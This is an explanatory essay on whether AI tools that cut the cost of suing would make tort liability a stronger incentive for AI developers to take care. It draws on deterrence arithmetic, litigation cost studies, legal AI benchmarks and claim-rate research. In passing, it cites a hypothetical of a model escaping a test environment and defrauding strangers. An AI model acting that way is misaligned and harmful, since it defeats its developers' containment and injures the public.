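# Cheap AI-assisted litigation and liability as an incentive for AI safety

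## How does liability make AI developers take care, and where does the cost of suing come in?

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate another person for harm. The injured person starts the case, rather than a prosecutor as in criminal law, and if the claim succeeds, the defendant usually pays money. Most claims over accidental harm fall under tort law, which covers wrongful injuries even when the people involved have no contract with each other. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it by deciding cases.

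Tort law matters for AI because few other rules yet bind the companies that build it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects it to be the main way advanced AI development is governed until stronger regulation arrives. The hope is that developers who expect to pay for injuries will spend money to prevent them, an effect economists call deterrence. Deterrence depends on injured people suing, and they have good reason not to sue if a lawsuit would cost more than it could bring in. AI tools can now draft complaints and look up case law for people without lawyers. If these tools make suing much cheaper, more injured people may sue and developers may become more careful. Weak cases may also multiply, with little effect on safety.

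### From injury to payment

A civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the claimant describes the harm and the legal basis for demanding payment. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and then they settle or go to trial. More than 95 percent of American cases end without a trial, according to Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). In 2025, for example, a federal court declined to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a Florida teenager who had used a chatbot. By January 2026, Ramakrishnan notes, the chatbot company and Google had agreed to settle it together with four related cases.

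What the claimant has to prove depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts judge reasonable care by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. A company that skips a test its competitors all run therefore gives the claimant useful evidence. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. This rule applies mostly to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Products liability, the law on defective goods, mixes the two rules, and American state courts have not clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

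In Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Legislatures have begun to make small changes to the law. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But the statute does not create strict liability, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out, and a company can still defend itself by showing that it tested its system and installed reasonable safeguards.

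The choice of liability rule also affects litigation costs. Shavell expects strict liability to bring more claims and negligence to bring more expensive ones, because under negligence the parties can also dispute whether the defendant was careful enough. Carelessness by an AI developer can be hard for an outsider to prove. Ramakrishnan thinks this burden may reduce victims' settlements and deter some victims from suing at all.

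### Why the prospect of paying buys safety

Liability gives people a reason to take care. A driver who has to pay for the harm he causes when he hits someone has reason to put his phone away and skip unnecessary trips, an example legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause a loss of 100, and the injurer (the party who might cause the accident) can choose among three levels of care. The last two columns show the injurer's expected total spending on care and damages under each rule.

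| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Injurer's total, strict liability | Injurer's total, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 5, while high care costs another 3 and reduces the loss by only 2 more. Strict liability and negligence both lead a self-interested injurer to choose moderate care. Under strict liability, the injurer bears the whole loss, so the level of care that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's. Under negligence, if courts treat moderate care as reasonable, an injurer who takes it owes nothing when an accident happens anyway.

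All of this assumes that every victim sues. If only half do, the injurer's total cost under strict liability is 7.5 with no care and 8 with moderate care, so carelessness is cheaper. Moderate care is cheaper only if the claim rate, the share of people with a legally valid injury who bring a claim, is above 60 percent. Under negligence the threshold is only 20 percent, because moderate care removes all of the injurer's liability rather than a third of it. This is an argument for negligence where few victims sue. But negligence requires courts to recognise reasonable care, and a careful company may still have to pay lawyers to prove that it was careful.

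Courts can also make up for victims who don't sue by raising damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that awards above the actual harm make sense mainly where an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If one victim in four sues and wins, damages of four times the harm restore the original incentive to take care. Cheaper lawsuits would instead increase the share of victims who sue.

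### What a developer can expect to pay

For a company deciding how much to spend on safety, the arithmetic comes down to one line:

*expected liability per injury = claim rate × (average payment + defence cost)*

Multiplying this by the number of injuries that a safety measure would prevent gives the most that a purely profit-minded developer would pay for the measure because of liability. A developer may also have other reasons to pay for it, such as protecting its reputation with customers. AI could change each of the three factors, but the direction is fairly clear only for the first.

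The claim rate should rise as suing gets cheaper. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter, and who chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Going alone is better than dropping the matter when the sum at stake exceeds the cost of drafting divided by the chance of winning. If drafting takes $3,000 worth of effort and the chance of winning is 30 percent, the sum must exceed $10,000. An AI tool that removes four fifths of the effort lowers that threshold to $2,000. But in the model, some of the people who now go alone would otherwise have sued through a lawyer, so they don't add to the claim rate.

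Other things besides money also keep people out of court. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that when a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Other victims face legal barriers. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a survey of American federal opinions in AI cases, found that courts often disposed of claims before considering the harm, because the claimant lacked standing (the right to bring that case) or the dispute belonged in private arbitration.

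Average payment means the average over all claims, including those that bring in nothing. Better-prepared claimants might raise it, but a lower price of suing may also draw in people with weaker cases than those who were willing to pay the old price, which would reduce it. *The New Pro Se* (2026) offers an early sign of the latter. It found that complaints it flagged as AI-written cited more law than others but were dismissed more often and had no advantage in win rate. If the claim rate doubles while the average payment halves, the developer's expected payments stay the same.

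Defence cost covers the developer's own lawyers and the staff time spent on a claim. Companies can use AI too, which ought to make each claim cheaper to answer, though longer and more numerous filings from the other side would push the cost back up. Law firms may also keep the savings instead of passing them on to clients. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 percent in 2025 while billable hours stayed nearly flat, and their model shows how the most expensive firms can raise their margins while AI improves the cheaper alternatives. If AI does lower a developer's defence costs, it weakens deterrence, because a developer that can fight claims cheaply has less to fear from an accident.

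The formula excludes the cost of defending against baseless suits, because the claim rate includes only people with a legally valid injury. Baseless suits add to a developer's expenses, but if they arrive no matter how careful it is, they give it no reason to be careful.

### A faulty agent and 1,000 victims

Suppose a fault in an AI agent costs 1,000 people $8,000 each, and a $3 million safety measure would have prevented it. Each victim who sues has a 50 percent chance of winning the full $8,000, and each side pays its own legal costs, as is usual in the United States. A claim then has an expected value of $4,000 minus the claimant's cost of pursuing it.

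| | Suing costs $10,000 | Suing costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a claim | −$6,000 | +$3,000 |
| Claim rate | 0% | 100% |
| Expected awards, all victims | $0 | $4 million |
| Developer's gain from buying the measure | −$3 million | +$1 million |

If suing costs $10,000, nobody sues, because even a victim certain to win would end up $2,000 poorer. The developer saves $3 million by leaving out the measure, and its customers lose $8 million. If suing costs $1,000, everybody sues, and the measure saves the developer $1 million more than it costs, before counting the developer's own legal fees.

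In a simpler version from Shavell, victims who lose 100 would have to spend 200 to claim it. They never sue, so injurers never take a precaution that would have cost them almost nothing. His example also shows that once suing becomes worthwhile, the threat of a lawsuit can lead the developer to pay for the precaution. The fault then does not occur, and there is nothing to sue about. Making it cheaper to sue could therefore, in principle, reduce the number of lawsuits.

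He also gives the opposite case, in which injurers can do nothing to reduce the risk. Victims will still sue whenever they expect to gain financially, and the money spent on those suits does nothing to improve safety. A victim deciding whether to sue thinks about the money she may recover and has no reason to count the effect on future accidents. So people may bring too many suits or too few, and neither a rise nor a fall in filings is good in itself.

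The example depends on convenient numbers. A fall in the cost of suing matters only if it crosses $4,000, so a fall from $10,000 to $5,000 would change nothing. (If victims' losses and chances of winning differed, the response would be gradual.) Even at the example's lower cost of suing, the measure pays for itself only if at least 750 of the 1,000 victims sue, or 500 if each claim also costs the developer $2,000 to defend. The example also assumes the fault is certain to occur without the measure. If the chance were one in two, expected awards would be $2 million, and the developer would skip a $3 million measure that prevents $4 million of expected harm, even if every victim were ready to sue.

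Negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan's illustration, an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, falls outside them. The example therefore also has to assume that the 1,000 victims have a valid claim, for instance under a consumer-protection statute or because courts have widened the duty of care as he recommends.

### Dean Ball and a commenter on the price of suing

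The idea that AI might solve the problem of litigation costs came up in the comments on a two-part essay that Dean Ball published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in February 2025. Ball is a policy researcher who considers liability a poor way to govern AI development. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how American judges and scholars widened companies' liability for their products in the mid-twentieth century, expecting companies to compete on safety. According to Ball, litigation and its costs then increased greatly, the insurance market went into crisis, and the system became a "casino" in which a few claimants win large sums and most get nothing. He acknowledges that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved.

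In the second part, Ball suggests a replacement in which AI companies and their business customers would divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. In return, the companies would be shielded from tort claims. He does not think this would handle catastrophes, but he does not trust liability to do so either, because he thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about losses that extreme.

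In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published that April, Ball (2025) opposes making developers pay for their customers' misuse. He writes that only about half of the compensation in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. He also argues that claimants go after whoever has the most money, and that judges and juries without technical expertise would end up writing the first safety standards for AI. He accepts, however, that a developer should face liability if its model escapes a test environment and starts defrauding strangers.

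A commenter, whom another reader called Cullen, replied that contracts do nothing for a bystander who never signed one. When a careless developer injures a bystander, somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer was better placed to prevent it. Cullen thought Ball's point about litigation costs was stronger, but that it "cuts both ways", because high costs also stop injured people from enforcing their rights and probably hurt victims far more than developers. He preferred to keep liability and lower the costs, and he hoped AI lawyers would cut them dramatically if bar associations did not prevent it.

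Ball was not persuaded, and answered that tort liability burdens businesses everywhere and that the law should confine it narrowly. He also asked Cullen about research that casts doubt on whether liability gets companies to take precautions. Cullen conceded some scepticism about negligence liability for catastrophic risks, but otherwise held that putting a price on harm, however imperfect, is among the better tools available.

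Cullen seems to be right about costs. In the example of the 1,000 victims, the $10,000 cost of a lawsuit protects the developer completely and helps nobody else. Cheaper lawyers would also address part of Ball's complaint, since victims would keep more of what they win. But lower legal fees would not resolve Ball's doubt about deterrence. The formula gives the amount a company should expect to pay, and managers may not act on it.

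Cullen also treats "litigation costs" as a single thing. A claimant may have to pay for drafting, court fees and expert witnesses, and it is not obvious which of these costs AI can cut. We also don't know how many injured people don't sue because of the cost, or how settlements and the courts would be affected if people with weak claims could sue as cheaply as people with strong ones. Even if suing is cheap, a victim still needs the law to recognise the harm and the developer to have enough money to pay for it. It is unclear how many of the harms that AI might cause would meet both conditions.

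## Which legal costs does AI cut?

As of late 2026, AI has made legal research and drafting much cheaper. It has done far less to reduce the cost of exchanging evidence, hiring expert witnesses and going to trial, which account for much of the expense of a serious case.

### What a lawsuit cost before AI

Litigation costs are hard to measure because many lawyers refuse to disclose them, citing client confidentiality (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013, *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*). The National Center for State Courts therefore estimated them from the hours lawyers spend on each task and the rates they charge. Its median estimates run from $43,238 for a car accident case to $122,140 for a malpractice case (Hannaford-Agor, *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*). Discovery (the exchange of documents and other evidence before trial) and trial are the most expensive stages in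 every type of case, according to IAALS's *Study on Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation Provides Insight into Court Access*.

The complaint takes up little of the work. When someone is hurt on another person's property, the National Center for State Courts' median hours for senior lawyers, junior lawyers and paralegals add up to 17.5 hours to start the case, 42 for discovery, 20 for settlement and 30 for other work before trial. An AI tool that did all the work of starting the case would save 16 percent of those hours. If it also halved the discovery work, it would save 35 percent.

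### How far AI has cut each cost

An injured person first has to learn that she has a claim. Chatbots are fairly good at explaining the law. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of 23 models by NextLadder Ventures and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In the test, a simulated person asked for help with a civil legal problem. The models met 78 to 87 percent of the experts' criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30 to 50 percent for naming a suitable local service, such as a legal aid group. Explanations also help only people who already suspect they have a legal problem.

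AI has cut the cost of drafting the most. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey released a benchmark in which an AI agent must produce a piece of legal work from a set of files. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) applied this standard to the first models tested. Zhang and colleagues report that the best pass rate rose from about 7 percent in May to 25 percent in October. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a later run on a corrected set of tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was in first place with 27 percent as of November 19. Because the tasks were corrected, this score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

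The model that passed 27 percent of tasks met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria, so its work was better than the pass rate suggests. If a task had 35 criteria and the model had a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only about 27 percent of the time and would miss one or two on average. The model took 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task. Another model, Muse Ember, passed 25 percent of tasks at 12 cents each. Somebody still has to find the mistakes, though, and a claimant without a lawyer may not be able to.

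Motions, which are requests to the judge, depend on legal research as well as drafting. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best models gave a fully correct answer to 63 percent of the civil litigation questions. Across all subjects, the leading model scored 56 percent, taking 52 minutes and costing $8.74 per question, while a model with a similar score took five minutes and cost 59 cents. Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities. That is a handicap in suits against AI developers, where a motion may depend on a question that courts disagree about, such as whether software counts as a product.

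AI does not reduce court fees, because legislatures and courts set them. These fees are a modest part of the cost of a large case, and claimants with little money can ask the court to waive them.

In discovery, AI can sort and summarise documents for much less than a paralegal would charge. But the claimant has to obtain the documents first, and the company that holds them can object to her requests. Faster reading does not remove the reasons for these disputes. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010) analysed a survey of lawyers in federal cases and found higher costs on both sides where the stakes were larger, the case lasted longer, or both parties requested electronic documents.

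The cost of expert witnesses has probably changed least. Their fee pays for a qualified person's opinion and time under questioning. AI can help a lawyer understand a technical report or prepare questions about it, but a claimant who needs an expert still has to hire one. AI can also shorten the preparation for a trial, but witnesses still have to testify, and the judge and jurors still have to hear them.

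AI reduces the hours a claimant spends writing, but she still has to attend hearings and wait for a decision, and she may lose. A lawyer who works for a contingency fee, a share of the award paid only if the client wins or settles, takes on part of that risk, while a claimant who represents herself bears all of it. AI also adds a risk, because models sometimes invent court decisions and judges can penalise whoever cites them.

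### Why cheaper documents may not bring cheaper results

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that AI makes legal documents cheaper to produce, but will not by default make it cheaper for clients to get the outcomes they want, such as a settlement or a judgment. They attribute this to licensing rules, opponents who also have AI, and the limited speed of judges and lawyers.

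American states allow only licensed lawyers to do legal work, which can include applying the law to a particular person's situation. In some states, breaking this rule is a felony. New York has a tick-box form for people sued over a debt, but it asks whether they want to invoke "laches" (the defence that the other side waited too long). The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the ruling. LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has been sued repeatedly for practising law without a licence. Nobody yet knows how courts will treat an AI tool that gives similar help, and Curl and colleagues think this uncertainty deters companies and nonprofits from offering one.

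Most states also limit who may share in legal fees, which keeps outside investors from building large firms for ordinary clients. The lawyers who serve those clients spend much of their day on non-legal work. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day and spent most of the rest finding clients, doing administration and chasing bills. Even if AI did no legal work, it could make these lawyers cheaper by taking over some of those tasks.

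The licensing rules seem to be a bigger obstacle to good legal help than to cheap complaints. They apply to whoever provides the help, and people can still represent themselves. General-purpose chatbots already answer legal questions, and more people have gone to federal court without a lawyer since 2022. The rules may instead hold back specialised services whose providers check the work and take responsibility for mistakes.

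The argument about opponents would apply even if states abolished these rules. A brief wins because it is better than the other side's, so if both sides use AI to write twice as much at half the cost per page, they spend the same as before and neither gains an advantage. A party can also gain by making the case more expensive for its opponent, and lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to object.

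Curl and colleagues' main historical evidence is what happened to discovery when companies moved their records onto computers. Discovery was already open to abuse, because the side requesting documents could ask for far more than it needed and the side holding them could hide the useful ones among irrelevant ones. In one case, lawyers printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them harder to read. Digital search should have made discovery cheaper, but there were also many more records to search. In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. Discovery accounts for between a third and a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produce more than 1,000 pages for every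 page they show at trial.

This evidence is weak, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish what digitisation caused. The company figures cover all litigation costs, so they would also rise if companies faced more lawsuits or paid higher hourly rates. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same eight years, so the real increase was roughly 40 percent, not 74 percent. The numbers come from companies and defence lawyers, who have an interest in showing that discovery costs too much. They also don't show what it would have cost to read the same mass of emails without search software. Still, the history makes it plausible that total spending can rise while each task gets easier.

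More discovery may also be worth having. Judges can limit disproportionate requests, so they may allow broader ones as reading documents becomes cheaper. In a suit against an AI developer, a broader request might turn up a test result proving that the company knew about a fault. The extra spending would then buy the claimant better evidence, though she would still need the money to pay for her side of discovery.

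If AI made all the paperwork nearly free, judges and lawyers would be the remaining limit on litigation. Curl and colleagues cite legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's rough prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could respond by taking longer, leaving more to their assistants, or making it harder to get into court. Courts could hire more judges or use AI themselves, but Arbel calculates that even moving all $2.7 billion of American civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 percent. Curl and colleagues don't want AI to replace human judges, which they acknowledge is a value judgment. The limit is therefore partly a choice, and society could relax it by, for instance, letting willing parties take small disputes to an AI arbitrator.

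### Claimants who could not sue at all

The escalation argument applies to disputes in which both sides already have lawyers. Someone who could not afford to sue without AI can gain from it even if the defendant has it too.

Zhang and colleagues' model of self-representation holds the chance of winning fixed, which leaves out the defendant's AI, but the model can be extended to include it. In the earlier example, drafting took $3,000 worth of effort and the claimant had a 30 percent chance of winning, so suing was worthwhile only for sums above $10,000. Suppose that AI cuts the claimant's drafting cost to $600 and the defendant's AI halves her chance of winning to 15 percent. Suing is now worthwhile for sums above $4,000. The threshold would rise back above $10,000 only if the defendant's AI pushed her chance below 6 percent. Claimants with more than $16,000 at stake gain less from suing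 than before, but suing was already worthwhile for them. On a $20,000 claim, the expected gain falls from $3,000 to $2,400.

But a defendant can also raise the claimant's costs. If its AI generates motions and document requests that take her $2,400 worth of effort to answer, her costs are back at $3,000 and her chance of winning is still lower than before. It is unclear how often this will happen. Each extra motion also costs the defendant money, so a company may not file many over a $5,000 claim. It has a strong incentive to file them when the claim is large or when thousands of similar ones might follow.

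Curl and colleagues expect AI to bring more disputes to court. Their argument is about what it costs to reach a given result, but deterrence also depends on how many people can seek a result at all. A company that faced no claims and now faces many has more reason to take care, even if each claim takes more work than necessary.

### Law firms' prices and hours

So far, AI has not made the most expensive lawyers cheaper. According to Zhang and colleagues, hourly rates at the largest American firms rose about 9 percent in 2025, while revenue grew 13 percent and hours stayed nearly flat. Hours at midsize firms, which charge less, grew roughly 5 percent in the second half of the year.

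Zhang and colleagues explain why competition from cheaper, AI-equipped firms need not force fees down. Suppose an expensive firm has some clients with routine work, who will leave if the price rises, and others with high-stakes work, who care more about the firm's judgment and reputation and mostly stay. When cheaper firms improve, they take the routine work. The expensive firm's remaining clients are less sensitive to price, so its most profitable fee goes up even though it has less work.

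In the simplest version of the model, where the expensive firm doesn't use AI itself, the best markup over cost is one divided by the clients' average price sensitivity:

*markup = 1 ÷ (share of routine work × its sensitivity + share of high-stakes work × its sensitivity)*

Sensitivity here means the fraction of demand the firm loses for each extra dollar on its hourly rate. Suppose it is 0.5 percent for routine work and 0.1 percent for high-stakes work. If half the firm's work is routine, its average sensitivity is 0.3 percent and its best markup is $333 an hour. If routine work shrinks to a fifth of the total, the average falls to 0.18 percent and the best markup rises to $556.

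The average rate can also rise because cheaper work has left, even if no prices change. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot separate these two effects or show how much AI contributed to either. Clients were moving work to cheaper firms well before generative AI. The revenue figures also include foreign offices and fixed fees, which the hours figures leave out.

These results bear more on the defendant's costs than on the claimant's, because the largest firms work mainly for companies. An AI developer facing a serious lawsuit would probably hire one of them, and if their fees don't fall, the lawsuit remains expensive to defend. Households have not reduced their spending on legal services either. In 2025, that spending was 12 percent above its pre-2020 trend in real terms, although it was already 9 percent above the trend in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

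### Did earlier technology make legal work more productive?

The economist William Baumol observed that prices rise faster in industries where productivity grows slowly. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker, so concerts become more expensive relative to televisions. Economists call this the cost disease. In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz asks whether it also affects legal services.

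Between 2001 and 2023, the price of legal services for American consumers rose 22 percent more than prices in general. The number of lawyers grew by 30 percent between 2000 and 2022, but federal case filings increased only slightly, and state filings fell in the years for which Abramowicz has data. He puts more weight on the decline in trials. In 1962, 12 percent of federal civil cases ended in a trial, but by 2017 only about 1 percent did, as one would expect if trials had become too expensive.

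This evidence is not conclusive. Price indices barely account for changes in quality, and nobody has a good measure of whether a lawyer in 2023 gets better results than one in 2001. Changes to court procedure might also explain the decline in trials. Part of the decline may reflect higher productivity, if lawyers have learned to resolve disputes earlier. Case filings are also a poor measure of output, because good legal advice can prevent a dispute.

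Abramowicz thinks that the law has stagnated and that AI will eventually change this, "perhaps not in the next decade, but in the years to follow." That timeline already looks too cautious for drafting and research, given how quickly the benchmark scores rose in 2026, but it may not be too cautious for trials. He compares live testimony to classroom teaching, which recorded lectures have not replaced, and notes that people may insist on human judgment however capable AI becomes.

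### A cheap complaint and a cheap lawsuit

Suppose a car's driver-assistance software steers a woman into a barrier, and she sues the manufacturer under products liability, claiming the software had a design defect. With AI, she could file a competent complaint within a week for little more than the court fee. To win, she also needs the company's internal test records, an engineer to testify that a safer design was feasible, and a doctor to testify about her injuries. The rest of the lawsuit could still cost her tens of thousands of dollars.

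| Cost | Needed to file the complaint? | Effect of AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that she has a claim | Yes | Large cut once she suspects the software |
| Drafting the complaint | Yes | Falls to a few dollars, plus the time to check it |
| Court fee | Yes | None |
| Answering a motion to dismiss | No | Large cut, but AI is less reliable where courts disagree |
| Obtaining and reading the test records | No | Cheaper to read, but the company can still resist handing them over |
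| Engineer and doctor | No | Little change |
| Trial | No | Cheaper to prepare, but no shorter |
| Her own time and risk | Some | Less time spent writing, with the same wait and much the same risk of losing |

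## Who sues today, and who would sue if it were cheaper?

Few people with a valid claim bring one. The clearest evidence comes from hospitals, because a doctor can judge from a patient's records whether careless treatment injured her, even if she never complained. Most other accidents leave no such records, so researchers can't count the people who could have claimed but didn't.

*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) reports results from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which matched the medical records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting, the estimated statewide claim rate was 1.5 percent, though with so few claims the true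 rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.2 percent.

Localio and colleagues also estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. The share of negligently injured patients who filed claims was lower than the 13 percent this ratio implies, because the reviewers judged that most claims in the sample came from patients whom negligence had not injured. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an interest in the question, points out in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims.

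In New York, patients injured by negligence filed malpractice claims at roughly twelve times the rate of patients in general (1.5 percent against 0.13 percent), according to Mello and Hemenway (2004). They still filed only a minority of the claims, because only about one patient in a hundred suffered such an injury. The paper, *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compares malpractice claims to a screening test for a rare disease. Even a good test can produce more false alarms than true ones, because so few of the people who take it are ill.

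The standard source on accidents in general is a telephone survey that RAND, a research institute, ran in the late 1980s. Interviewers called randomly chosen American households to find people who had recently had an accident, and later asked some of them whether they had claimed. The survey left out fatal injuries and those caused by medicines (Hensler 2012, *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States*). *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues 1991) reports that only 19 percent of the injured considered a claim. About 10 percent made one. *Real World Torts* (Galanter 1996) cites claim rates from the same survey of 44 percent for motor vehicle injuries, 7 percent for injuries at work and 3 percent for everything else.

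The RAND percentages are shares of all injuries, including those where there is nobody to sue, such as a fall from one's own ladder. The claim rate among people with a valid case is therefore probably higher than 10 percent. Motorists may claim so often because they usually know who hit them, and that person usually has insurance.

### How many claims are sound?

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined how many existing claims involved an injury and a medical error. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five malpractice insurers. They found no injury in 3 percent of the claims. Among claims with an injury, 63 percent involved a medical error.

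Payments followed the merits fairly well. Claimants received money in 73 percent of the cases with an error and 28 percent of those without. The average payment was $521,560 with an error and $313,205 without. Counting unpaid claims, a claim involving an error brought in about four times as much on average as one without. More claimants went unpaid despite an error than were paid without one.

These results look much better than New York's, partly because Studdert's reviewers looked for medical error, which is a broader category than the negligence Localio's reviewers looked for. Studdert's reviewers also had the insurer's whole file, including evidence that came out during the dispute, while Localio's worked from medical records. But Studdert's reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced them, and they considered almost a quarter of the claims close calls.

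Studdert and colleagues found little sign that lawyers were gambling on doubtful cases. Lawyers doing that would pick close calls with very serious injuries, and the claims without an error did not fit that pattern. The researchers think it more likely that patients and their lawyers can't tell what happened until they have filed. Someone injured by an AI product would often be in the same position, because the developer has the evidence about how the product was tested.

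### From injury to claim

Cost is only one of the things that stop people from claiming, and it often comes late in the process. The legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described that process around 1980 as "naming, blaming, and claiming". Kritzer, who studies how lawsuits develop, explains that a person must first recognise that she has suffered an injury, then hold a person or company responsible, and finally ask them for a remedy. If they refuse, she has a dispute, which she may drop, take to a lawyer or bring to court.

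A later RAND survey shows how many people drop out at each step. It asked more than 17,000 adults about significant injuries and illnesses in 2017. Ellen Bublick reviewed the results for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Her figures work out to 261 of every 1,000 affected people blaming someone else, 71 seeking compensation and 21 suing.

Cheaper lawsuits would not directly help the 739 who blamed nobody. Many of them were surely right, since most illnesses are no one's fault. Others may have had a good claim without knowing it, like a patient who blames a late diagnosis on bad luck when the software that read her scan had missed a tumour.

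Another 190 people blamed someone but did not pursue it. A lower price would not change the minds of those who thought claiming was wrong or who had already received enough money from other sources. It might persuade those who thought claiming would not be worth the trouble. If all 71 people who sought compensation had sued, the number of lawsuits would have more than tripled, but only 7 percent of the injured and ill would have sued. Severity seems to matter a great deal, since 93 percent of people who blamed someone for an extremely serious injury or illness sought compensation.

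### When is a claim worth filing?

Once a person blames a company and wants money from it, economists assume that she sues if the claim has a positive expected value. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, writes this as a formula. With *p* as her chance of winning, *A* as the award and *c* as the cost of suing, her average gain is

*p(A − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pA − c*

A claimant sues if her chance of winning, *p*, multiplied by the award, *A*, is greater than the cost of suing, *c*. The award therefore has to exceed *c/p*, the same threshold as in Zhang and colleagues' model. When suing costs $10,000, a claimant with an 80 percent chance of winning needs more than $12,500 at stake, and one with a 10 percent chance needs more than $100,000. If the cost falls to $1,000, those thresholds fall to $1,250 and $10,000. The lower cost brings in both strong claims for small sums and weak claims for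 large ones.

Many injured Americans let a contingency-fee lawyer decide whether their case is worth bringing. A lawyer who pays for the work and takes a third of the award needs an expected award of at least three times the cost of the work to break even. If the work costs $10,000 and the chance of winning is 80 percent, the award has to be at least $37,500.

Contingency fees work well for people without savings. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (2024) analyses the statements that contingency-fee lawyers in New York City must file when they finish a case, even if they settled or abandoned it before going to court. Between 2003 and 2013, residents of the richest quarter of zip codes made about 40 percent fewer claims per person than residents of the poorest quarter. Almost all of the difference was in small claims. For recoveries above $100,000, residents of rich and poor areas made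 claims at nearly the same rate.

Poorer New Yorkers may suffer more injuries. A few thousand dollars also means more to them, and the hours spent on a claim cost them less in lost wages. The study's measures of injury are too rough to show how much each factor matters, and because they describe whole neighbourhoods, they can't be used to calculate a claim rate. Still, the results make it hard to argue that poverty keeps people with ordinary injury claims from getting a lawyer. Contingency-fee lawyers also take some small cases, since more than half of the claims that paid anything paid $20,000 or less.

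People whom lawyers turn away probably have the most to gain from cheap legal help. In RAND's later survey, lawyers had rejected 53 percent of the people who contacted them, more than double the rate thirty years earlier, usually because the case would cost too much or had too little chance of bringing in money. Such a case may be weak, sound but small, or sound but expensive to prove. The effect of cheaper lawsuits depends on how many cases there are of each kind, which the survey figures don't show.

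### One thousand people at three prices

Suppose 1,000 people blame an AI company for a loss. Strong claims have an 80 percent chance of winning and weak ones a 10 percent chance. Large claims are for $50,000 and small ones for $5,000.

| Claim | People | Expected award | Highest price at which they sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and large | 100 | $40,000 | Just under $40,000 |
| Strong and small | 500 | $4,000 | Just under $4,000 |
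| Weak and large | 200 | $5,000 | Just under $5,000 |
| Weak and small | 200 | $500 | Just under $500 |

Assume also that courts decide correctly, so that the people who would win are exactly those with a valid claim. There are 520 of them, including a few whose cases looked weak. The results at three prices are:

| | Suing costs $10,000 | Suing costs $4,500 | Suing costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
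| People who sue | 100 | 300 | 800 |
| People who win | 80 | 100 | 500 |
| Win rate | 80% | 33% | 63% |
| Claim rate | 15% | 19% | 96% |

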